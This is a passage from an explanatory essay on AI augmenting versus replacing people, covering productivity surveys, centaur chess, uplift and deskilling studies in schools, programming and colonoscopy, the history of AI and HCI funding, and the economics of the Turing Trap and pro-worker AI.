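The same survey suggests that much of the work has moved rather than disappeared. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Speeding up the earlier stages runs into the same limit as Licklider's graphs, because a laboratory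 that can run only ten experiments a month cannot test a hundred good ideas in that time.

The seven-hour figure is uncertain. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and Google sells AI. More importantly, the scientists had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Somebody who works 40 hours instead of 47 has cut their time by about 15%. METR's developers overestimated their savings by much more than that, and if the scientists did the same, AI actually slowed them down. Scientists may be better judges, but we can't tell from a survey. Their reports of bottlenecks are more believable, since it is easier to notice a queue for the laboratory than to estimate time saved.

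In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave similar reasons to doubt that the gain was that large, and noted that the answer depends on which tasks people have in mind. A developer who makes ten charts a week because AI makes them easy may be ten times faster at making charts, but if they used to get by with one, the other nine may be worth very little.

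InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The models improved considerably over that year. Developers may have spent more time correcting AI output or forgotten how long tasks used to take, or Atlassian may have surveyed different people.

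In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied scientists' ChatGPT messages as well as survey responses. In the messages of 1,819 academic scientists, they found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed more expertise. This is evidence that scientists stay involved, but it doesn't show that the other two-thirds of the answers were right. In the survey, 98% of respondents said they expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast, and it comes from people who had signed up for a ChatGPT research plan.

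Few studies have directly measured how much scientists gain from AI, and researchers have had to discard a well-known one. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 study of AI and scientists' productivity, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### Chess teams, and whether synergy lasts

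People and computers have played chess as teams since the 1990s. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, when he was world champion. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) credits him with introducing "centaur chess", in which a player consults a program during the game. In 1998, a month after beating Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers, Kasparov drew 3–3 with him in a centaur match in León, Spain. Each player's program caught his tactical mistakes, so Kasparov could no longer win by making fewer of them.

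In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. They were skilled at running the programs, including deciding which lines to examine more deeply and what to do when the programs disagreed. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a powerful machine.

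People could add strength at that time because the programs had weaknesses that a person could learn to spot, such as poor judgment of blocked positions and long-term plans. During the 2010s the programs lost most of these weaknesses, and a person who overruled a program was increasingly likely to be wrong. There is no agreed date when people stopped helping. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, almost all top-level games now end in draws. This could mean that people have nothing left to add, or that good play by both sides always leads to a draw, in which case a small human contribution would not show up in the results.

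The earlier arithmetic shows why synergy fades. When the person scores 70 and the AI scores 90, there are 7 questions in 100 that only the person gets right. If the AI improves to 99, that number falls below one. To benefit from such a question, the person would have to distinguish it from about 30 others that the AI gets right and they get wrong. The 2024 review found positive synergy when the person was better and negative synergy when the AI was better, so synergy should disappear from one task after another as AI improves.

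Negative synergy is avoidable, though. A person who knows that the AI is better at a task can leave the task to it, which brings the synergy up to zero, and spend their time on something the AI does badly. Most jobs include many tasks, and few have a goal as clear as checkmate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. So people can still contribute, at least at Epoch, although the test did not measure how well they would do with the models' help.

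On a single well-defined task, positive synergy is probably temporary, and in chess it seems to have lasted ten to twenty years. It may last much longer for a whole job, because people can move to the parts where they still help. The gain can stay positive after synergy ends. Professional go players, for example, have improved since 2016 by studying programs they have no hope of beating.

### Scoring the team

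Under Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposed "centaur evaluations", developers would compete on the joint score of a person and an AI. *UpBench* (2025) summarises the proposal as a way to measure how far the AI augments people and how well the two collaborate. A developer could then climb the rankings without making the AI more accurate. In the 70/90/84 example, the pair would reach 90 if the AI helped its user choose correctly on six more of the 34 questions where only one of them was right. It might do this by flagging uncertain answers or by showing the step that its answer depended on.

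A team score can mislead, because a team with a very good AI will score highly even if the person accepts everything the AI produces. Researchers also need scores for the person and the AI working alone. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants who did best with AI used it to find a better approach to the problem as well as to write the code.

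Measuring how much people gain from AI is expensive. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 in engineers' pay for every new model, and perhaps ten times as much if the work needs experts. Running the AI alone on the same tasks needs no engineers. People also remember what they have done, so someone who has solved a problem with one model can't fairly test the next model on it.

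Because individuals differ, measuring the gain precisely also takes many participants. Goh and colleagues' trial of 50 physicians measured it only to within about 6 points either way. Cutting that to 3 points would take around 200 physicians, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Recruiting them takes time, and the model may be obsolete by the end of the trial. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless consider the practical problems surmountable and compare them to others that the field has overcome.

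The score for the person alone is also becoming hard to obtain. *Cyborg evals* argues that almost all software engineers now depend on language models, and gives the example of a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and takes them 20 hours without AI today. This dependence can inflate the measured gain. If a person's score without AI fell from 70 to 60 while their score with it stayed at 84, the gain would rise from 14 to 24, even though they achieved no more with AI than before.

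METR has tried a design that avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI, by giving every participant a model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers could repeat this design for each new model. But it only compares how people do with different models, so it cannot show how they would have done without AI, or whether Fable 5 would have finished sooner by itself.

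## What people can do once the tool is removed

Retained capability is how well a person performs without a tool after a period of using it. Suppose somebody scores 70 before they start using an AI, 84 with it, and 62 without it a year later. The augmentation gain was 14 points at the start. If the person still scores 84 with the AI after a year, nobody who looks only at their assisted work will notice that they have lost 8 points of their own ability. If the AI has improved in the meantime, their assisted score might have risen to 90 despite that loss.

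To measure the AI's effect, researchers need a comparison group that worked without it, because the 8-point drop doesn't show how a trainee's score would have changed without the AI. A trainee who would have reached 78 after a year of ordinary work is 16 points worse off, while one whose score would have fallen to 62 anyway has lost nothing to the AI. Both groups have to take the final test without AI. Most experiments so far have waited an hour or a week before that test, rather than a year.

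### Why skills fade or never form

The simplest cause is lack of practice. Somebody who stops writing code gets worse at it, just as they would if they were promoted to manager.

People can also complete a task without doing the parts that teach them anything. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) names three processes that build lasting skill and that AI can displace: retrieval, elaboration and error monitoring. A student who solves a problem alone has to recall the method, connect it to what they already know, and notice mistakes, while one who reads a finished solution may follow every line without doing any of this.

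Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two further causes. The first is that after a few answers that arrive in seconds, people start to find ten minutes of unaided work unreasonably long, so they hand more of it to the AI. The second is that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do, so they judge their own ability poorly, and those who overestimate it have little reason to practise.

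A radiologist with 20 years' experience whose skills fade can probably recover them with practice, but a trainee who has always had AI may never have developed them. Ke and colleagues, writing about medical education, call this "never-skilling". The trainee will also find it hard to notice when the AI is wrong. Hamsa Bastani, who studies how AI affects learning, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may not build the basic skills they need to use it well.

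### School mathematics with two chatbots

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with no AI. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other was a tutor that gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers. According to PsyPost, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions for about fifty classes.

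The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the tutor by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had one. In a class that would otherwise have averaged 60, that difference would lower the average to about 50.

The tutor largely prevented this loss. But its students had more than doubled their practice grades and still ended up roughly where they would have been without AI, so those grades were a very poor measure of their learning. The trial covered one school and a few topics. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students would also be more tempted to rely on it for answers.

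### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test at Anthropic with 52 professional programmers. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a Python program do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code correctly if asked. Everybody then took a quiz without AI.

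The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The widest gap was on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think the programmers learned by fixing these errors.

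The AI group was not significantly faster on average either, because some people spent up to 11 minutes talking to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. Four people had the AI write everything, and they finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Four others repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code. They did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. Two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86%.

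These groups are very small, and the people in them chose how to use the AI, so the more curious programmers may have learned more however they used it. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The overall difference between the two halves is more reliable because access to AI was assigned at random. It shows that people failed to pick up a new skill, but doesn't show whether they lost an old one.

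### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues tested whether people also try less hard after using AI. In their first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked on 15 fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5 for the first 12. It had been given each solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it.

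That gap is too large because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test with AI. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they decided whom to drop using a test taken before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with scores of 71% and 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%, and skipping was again more common among people who had used AI.

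In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the AI available and ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it, though both groups had worked alone. The people who ignored the AI were evidently different to begin with, in a way that the short opening test had missed. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

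The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and they started the final problems seconds after the AI was removed, so some may just have been annoyed at losing it. The experiments show a real short-term effect, but nobody knows whether it would last until the next day.

### Doctors looking for polyps

Doctors' skills are a better test of whether AI weakens something people could already do. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies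 they did without the software.

A fall of 6 points matters, because patients whose doctors miss adenomas are more likely to get cancer later. But the study compared two periods without assigning patients at random, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have made a difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be fairly small.

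A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
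| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's change from before to after was significant. The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they didn't learn much from it, and it did them no detectable harm.

The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors used the software for some patients and not others during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on. This habit might carry over to the next patient and fade within weeks. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the software, and may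 not have relied on it enough to lose anything.

Some evidence points in the other direction. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the records of six doctors and found that training with the software improved the quality of later colonoscopies, though six doctors are far too few to settle the question. Experienced doctors may get temporarily worse while they alternate between working with AI and without it, but there is no good evidence that they permanently lose skill.

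### The MIT essay study

The study that got the most attention is one of the weakest. In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes. They reported that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They called the result "cognitive debt". According to a November 2026 Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote a line from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others.

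In a comment on the MIT study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) list many problems. By their calculation, a study of this design needs about 159 people. The MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining how they had chosen them, and described one result in opposite ways in two parts of the paper. Weaker connectivity need not mean less thinking, since shifts in attention could also produce it. Someone who can't quote a sentence may still understand the argument. People who had used a search engine quoted as well as people with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that all outside help adds to the debt.

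Another, simpler explanation for the 83% is that people can't quote what they didn't write. Only the fourth session tested what people could still do without the tool. In that session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided used it. Only 18 people took part across both groups. The study is reasonable evidence that people pay less attention to an essay when a model writes it, but it can't show that using ChatGPT damages anyone's ability to think.

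### Students who learned more with AI

An experiment with a similar task found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test than students who couldn't, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The first test had five questions, so 7.2 points is about one extra right answer for every three students. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance.

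Most of the AI users had ChatGPT explain things, but about 9% only had it write for them. This group's first essays got much better marks than those of students without AI, but a week later, writing without ChatGPT, they did no better. The group was perhaps seven people, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Contractor and Reyes fixed the time students spent on the work, so those with AI spent as long as everyone else and used some of the time they saved on writing to read and search. At home, a student who finishes early can do something else. Fortune (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese students in which AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, while monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. According to Contractor and Reyes, students who rushed their homework account for most of the loss, and AI users who took as long over it as other students did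 just as well in exams. Careless students may finish faster with or without AI, but less time on task would explain much of the conflict between the studies.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports this with 3.2 million records from an American mathematics platform. It compares problems that students can easily paste into a chatbot with graph-based problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of getting such problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph-based ones, which would lower a 75% chance of a correct answer to about 69%.

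Walker and colleagues judged that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection on AI in education gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those concern students using AI. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces the work for them, but that neither use consistently improves learning. They found few studies of schoolchildren in the United States and none that establish whether gains last. One of the longer follow-ups tested 85 Brazilian undergraduates 45 days after they had prepared a presentation. Those who had used ChatGPT remembered less than those who had not, and had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others.

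### Writing, calculators and Otto's notebook

People have long worried that relying on a tool weakens their own abilities. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful, since they will rely on marks instead of memory. The king was probably right, since hardly anyone today can recite an epic poem, but few people would give up writing to regain that skill. Similarly, few adults mind that calculators have made them slow at long division.

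*The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives this attitude a theoretical basis. In its main example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job for him as memory does for Inga. On this view, testing people without their AI is like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he has got worse at finding museums. The 84 in the opening example is then the person's true score, and the 62 is their score with part of their mind removed.

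This is a good reply if the tool is nearly always there. If the person has the AI for a share p of their work, their average score is

84p + 62(1 − p)

which is higher than the original 70 whenever p is more than 8/22, or about 36%. For the trainee who would have reached 78 without AI, the figure is 16/22, or about 73%. Anyone who has the AI for nine jobs out of ten comes out ahead on average in both cases. But an average treats every job as equally important, and a surgeon whose software crashes in the middle of an operation won't care about the other nine.

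The tool also has to be trustworthy. Otto accepts what is written in his notebook without checking, which is reasonable because he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggested that it might matter that Otto had consciously accepted each entry in the past. A person's own notes meet that condition, and so would the trails in a Memex. A chatbot's answer usually doesn't, because the user is seeing the claim for the first time.

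The reply is weakest when people need the lost skill to supervise the tool. People don't need long division to check a calculator, because calculators are almost never wrong, though a rough idea of the answer helps them notice a mistyped digit. But if AI-written code is right 19 times out of 20, somebody has to find the faulty case, and Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in debugging. They worry that companies will ask people who never learned to find such faults to oversee AI-written code. Human oversight of AI in general depends on the same kind of skill.

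Liu and colleagues add that a child who uses a calculator for fractions without understanding them will struggle later, in algebra. An adult who lets a model write routine letters loses little that they will miss, but a medical student who lets one make every diagnosis is much worse off, even if the model is usually right, because patients will one day rely on that student to catch its mistakes.

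### Designs that preserved learning

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI and steered a randomly chosen group towards learning from it. In four of them, that group did better on later tests. A tutor that withheld answers raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, which would move an average student to roughly the 58th percentile. Written advice on how to use the AI had about the same effect, making students take notes had a slightly smaller one, and a structured sequence of prompts raised scores by 0.78 standard deviations. The other two experiments found no improvement in learning.

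Withholding the answer does not always help students learn. Walker and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which 199 American college students learned more when GPT-5 immediately gave them the correct answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. Bastani's tutor also held back answers, but its hints came from teachers who knew the material and the class. An unhelpful hint probably just wastes the student's time. Walker and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from making students wait for AI or attempt a problem first.

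A more promising arrangement is to have the person do the task while the AI only coaches, so that it can't take over the work. In a trial described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones, although the developers had given the AI fairly little guidance on how to teach.

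Requiring students to show they can do the work may also help. In a trial with 6,997 American middle school pupils, adding an AI tutor to a mathematics platform did not improve their learning overall. The tutor helped with only one practised question, and only for pupils who had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. Another option is to make help slightly expensive. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for less help when each request cost them more. They also seemed to improve more on their own, but the difference was small enough that it could easily be chance.

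Liu and colleagues doubt that optional study modes will do much, because users can always switch to the ordinary chatbot with one click. An experiment with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England gives this view some support. Pupils who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more of what they read than those who used only the chatbot. The pupils nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more, so a company that let its users choose would end up selling the design that taught them less.

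## Why industry pursues replacement, and the case against it

Some pupils prefer the chatbot that teaches them less, which gives companies one reason not to build for augmentation. Employers may give companies a stronger reason, since a tool that makes staff more capable can also make them more expensive to employ. Augmentation had lost out to AI for research funding long before economists took up that argument.

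### How augmentation lost its funding

Engelbart's laboratory broke up within about ten years of the 1968 demonstration. Several of his engineers, including English, left in the early 1970s for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. His government sponsors withdrew, and in the late 1970s his institute sold the system to the computer company Tymshare.

Human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, competed with AI for money and students. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) describes a repeating cycle in which HCI did well when AI did badly. Even Licklider helped AI take the lead. In 1962 he took charge of computing research at ARPA, a US defence agency that later funded AI generously. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started with $14 million for 1963, in 2009 dollars, and received over $20 million a year by the late 1960s.

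AI researchers also promised more. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Anyone who believed this forecast had little reason to work on improving tools such as text editors.

When the expected machine was not built, sponsors cut AI's budget. British funding almost vanished after a critical government report in 1973, and ARPA ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975, while HCI grew. AI funding returned after Japan launched an ambitious AI project in 1981. By 1988 one American defence programme was spending $400 million a year on AI. MCC, an American research consortium where Grudin worked, rejected some HCI proposals because they did not promise to raise productivity tenfold. By 1991 AI was in decline again, and attendance at its main American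 conference had fallen from over 4,000 to under 2,000.

The budgets and attendance figures are well documented, but the claim that HCI grew because AI shrank is Grudin's interpretation, and the dates don't fit it perfectly. The first conference in HCI's main series took place in 1983, and the Macintosh succeeded in 1985, both during an AI boom.

Like AI researchers, who hoped to do without the user, HCI researchers did not really continue Engelbart's work. He wanted a system that rewarded long practice. They concentrated on people who choose to use a product and are new to it, so they wanted designs that beginners could use without training.

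Terry Winograd seems to have moved from AI to HCI more because of ideas than budgets. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, says Winograd later gave up the belief that AI rests on symbolic representations of the world. In the 1980s Winograd and Fernando Flores wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which, according to the University of Colorado, criticised AI research and suggested new ways to fit computers into human activity. In *Shifting viewpoints*, Winograd (2006) argues that the division between rationalistic and design-minded researchers is deeper than the one between AI and HCI, and that both fields contain both kinds.

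### The violin and the cheap operator

The computer scientist Alan Kay said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that most people don't want to learn the violin. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* accepts this for consumers but asks why professionals, who have every reason to practise, didn't get tools like this either. It argues that employers care about the performance of the whole system, which they can often improve more cheaply by making the machine smarter and hiring less skilled people, who are also easier to replace. The blogger had worked in derivatives trading, where banks were moving traders' know-how into software.

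This is a later interpretation and doesn't show that anybody rejected Engelbart's system for this reason. Gene Golovchinsky, commenting on the post, pointed out that a hard task does not call for a hard interface. Pilots need years of training to fly, but a confusing cockpit benefits nobody. The spread of easy software is therefore weak evidence that employers wanted unskilled staff.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggesting that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere. A firm may profit from this even if it produces less, because its owners can keep a larger share of what it produces.

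### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) is the best-known account of what happens when engineers aim to imitate people. Its name comes from Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. If AI lets workers do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them, and the workers can insist on a share of what they produce. But employers need workers less when AI copies what they already do. Wealth and power then pass to whoever controls the machines, and everyone else may have no way to get them back.

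An invented example shows how this affects wages. A mechanic does ten repairs a day, each worth $50 to a garage, and could earn $200 a day elsewhere. The garage would pay up to $500, the mechanic would accept $200, and they split the difference at $350. In general,

wage = (P + V − F)/2

where P is the mechanic's pay elsewhere, V is the value of their repairs, and F is what the garage could earn without them. Now suppose the garage gets one of two AI systems. The first is free and helps the mechanic do 15 repairs a day. The second can do the usual ten repairs by itself at a cost of $250 a day.

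| | Value of mechanic's repairs | Garage's profit without mechanic | Wage | Garage's profit with mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $500 | $0 | $350 | $150 |
| AI that helps | $750 | $0 | $475 | $275 |
| AI that could replace | $500 | $250 | $225 | $275 |

In the last row, the garage never switches the AI on. The mechanic does the same work as before but takes a pay cut of $125, because the garage could now manage without them. The garage makes $275 with either system, so it has no reason to prefer the one that produces 50% more repairs. If the replacement cost $240 a day instead of $250, the garage would earn $280 and prefer the replacement. If it cost less than $200, the garage would dismiss the mechanic.

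Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, managers and politicians all lean towards replacement. Engineers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine into an existing process and measure the saving, whereas reorganising the business around a new ability is slow and risky. Politicians tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

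His own account of history makes the trap look less inevitable. He says that augmentation mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, during which median wages rose more than tenfold. Markets apparently produced that augmentation despite the temptations he describes. He replies that newer technologies are different, and some figures support him. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, labour's share of US national income fell from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016, and its share in manufacturing fell from 74% to 46%. Automation was probably not the only cause of these declines.

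### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues want more "pro-worker" technology, which makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This is a stricter standard than augmentation, because a tool can help workers do more and still lower their wages. For example, if AI helps mechanics in every garage do 15 repairs a day, competition may push the price of a repair down from $50 to $30. Each mechanic then brings in $450 a day, and the daily wage falls to $325, below what they earned without AI.

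For this reason, they classify only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. Fibre-optic cables and automatic lighting, for example, gave electricians new things to install. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

They describe three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, which makes the mechanics' training worthless. The second suggests tests to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. It lets mechanics attempt harder repairs, but it also lets novices compete with experienced staff. The third retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job that hardly anybody does yet, so it takes work from almost no one.

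The real examples are less clear-cut. American patent examiners have a tool that finds documents similar to one they consider relevant, even when the wording differs. If they use the time it saves to make deeper comparisons, their expertise may become more valuable, but if they process applications faster, the office may need fewer of them. A Chinese delivery company added a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with impaired hearing. These couriers had received worse customer reviews than other couriers with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and they then outperformed their hearing colleagues, probably because they had typically worked more hours and stayed longer in the job.

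Acemoglu and colleagues blame the shortage of tools that make people more capable on misaligned incentives and on an ideology that treats AGI as the highest goal of computer science. Unger and Narayanan also think the bias toward replacement is partly cultural. Acemoglu and colleagues add that a tool can be useful to an expert without being reliable, whereas a machine working alone has to be almost perfect. That argument gets weaker as models improve.

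They propose nine policies. The most practical is to use the government's buying power in health care and education. Public insurance pays for 43% of US health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. They also want governments to hire AI experts, fund research on collaboration, award competitive prizes, tax labour and software equally, enforce competition law and give workers a say in how employers use AI. People would get more control over AI trained on their expertise, and governments would relax licensing rules so that, for example, nurses with good tools could do some of a doctor's work.

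In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to the whole idea of pro-worker AI. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it also makes it cheaper. Teaching everybody to read likewise reduced the advantage of those who already could, and nobody calls that anti-worker. He adds that nobody can reliably predict which tools will create new tasks, and that most of the nine policies don't correct any identified bias in the market.

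Gans is right that the definition favours people who already have scarce skills. Relaxing licences is particularly hard to reconcile with the definition, because doctors would face more competition. Equal taxation is least vulnerable to his criticism, because it would remove a specific incentive to replace people without requiring anyone to decide in advance which inventions are good for workers.

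### When institutions no longer need people

Brynjolfsson's argument also applies to politics. People whose knowledge a business depends on can demand a say in its decisions as well as more money. Once software contains that knowledge, somebody can own it, copy it and concentrate it in one place.

Some AI safety researchers make a broader argument about what they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work, and a government that relies on conscripts has to consider what they will tolerate. If machines did the work and the fighting, these reasons would weaken. People could lose influence a little at a time, without any AI rebelling or anybody planning it.

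People have protections other than their usefulness. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working. But pensioners vote, and many of the workers who pay for them expect to be pensioners one day. States that live on oil need little tax from anyone's work, and many treat their citizens badly. But Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has done well. Good institutions may therefore survive the replacement of human workers if people build them beforehand, though no country has yet tested this with a population whose work nobody needs.

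Augmentation can protect people's bargaining power only while they still improve the result. An AI can improve a person's performance and still do better alone, in which case an employer gets the best result by leaving the person out. If that became true of most jobs, people would have to rely on votes, laws or part ownership of the machines.

### AGI as a scientific target

Other critics argue that AGI is a poor goal for science, regardless of its effect on wages. Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2018 that imitating human intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for augmenting people or for running large systems safely. One of his examples was a road full of self-driving cars that exchange information, which may need something more like air traffic control than a good copy of a human driver.

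Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a goal for the field should be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that each popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. An AI that is best at every possible problem cannot exist, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method beats all others on everything. An AI that matches people is not general, in their view, because people aren't general. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. A definition based on economically valuable work would require testing an ever-growing list of tasks.

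Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reply that human brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Much of this is a complaint about the word "general". The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including random ones that nobody has, so it doesn't rule out a machine that is good at everything people care about. The complaint about measurement is stronger, but it also applies to their proposal. They want AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important and would measure how fast it learns, but somebody still has to decide what is important. Their goal would also replace people at least as thoroughly as AGI would. Of these objections, only Jordan's supports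 augmentation much.

### Automation that opens jobs to others

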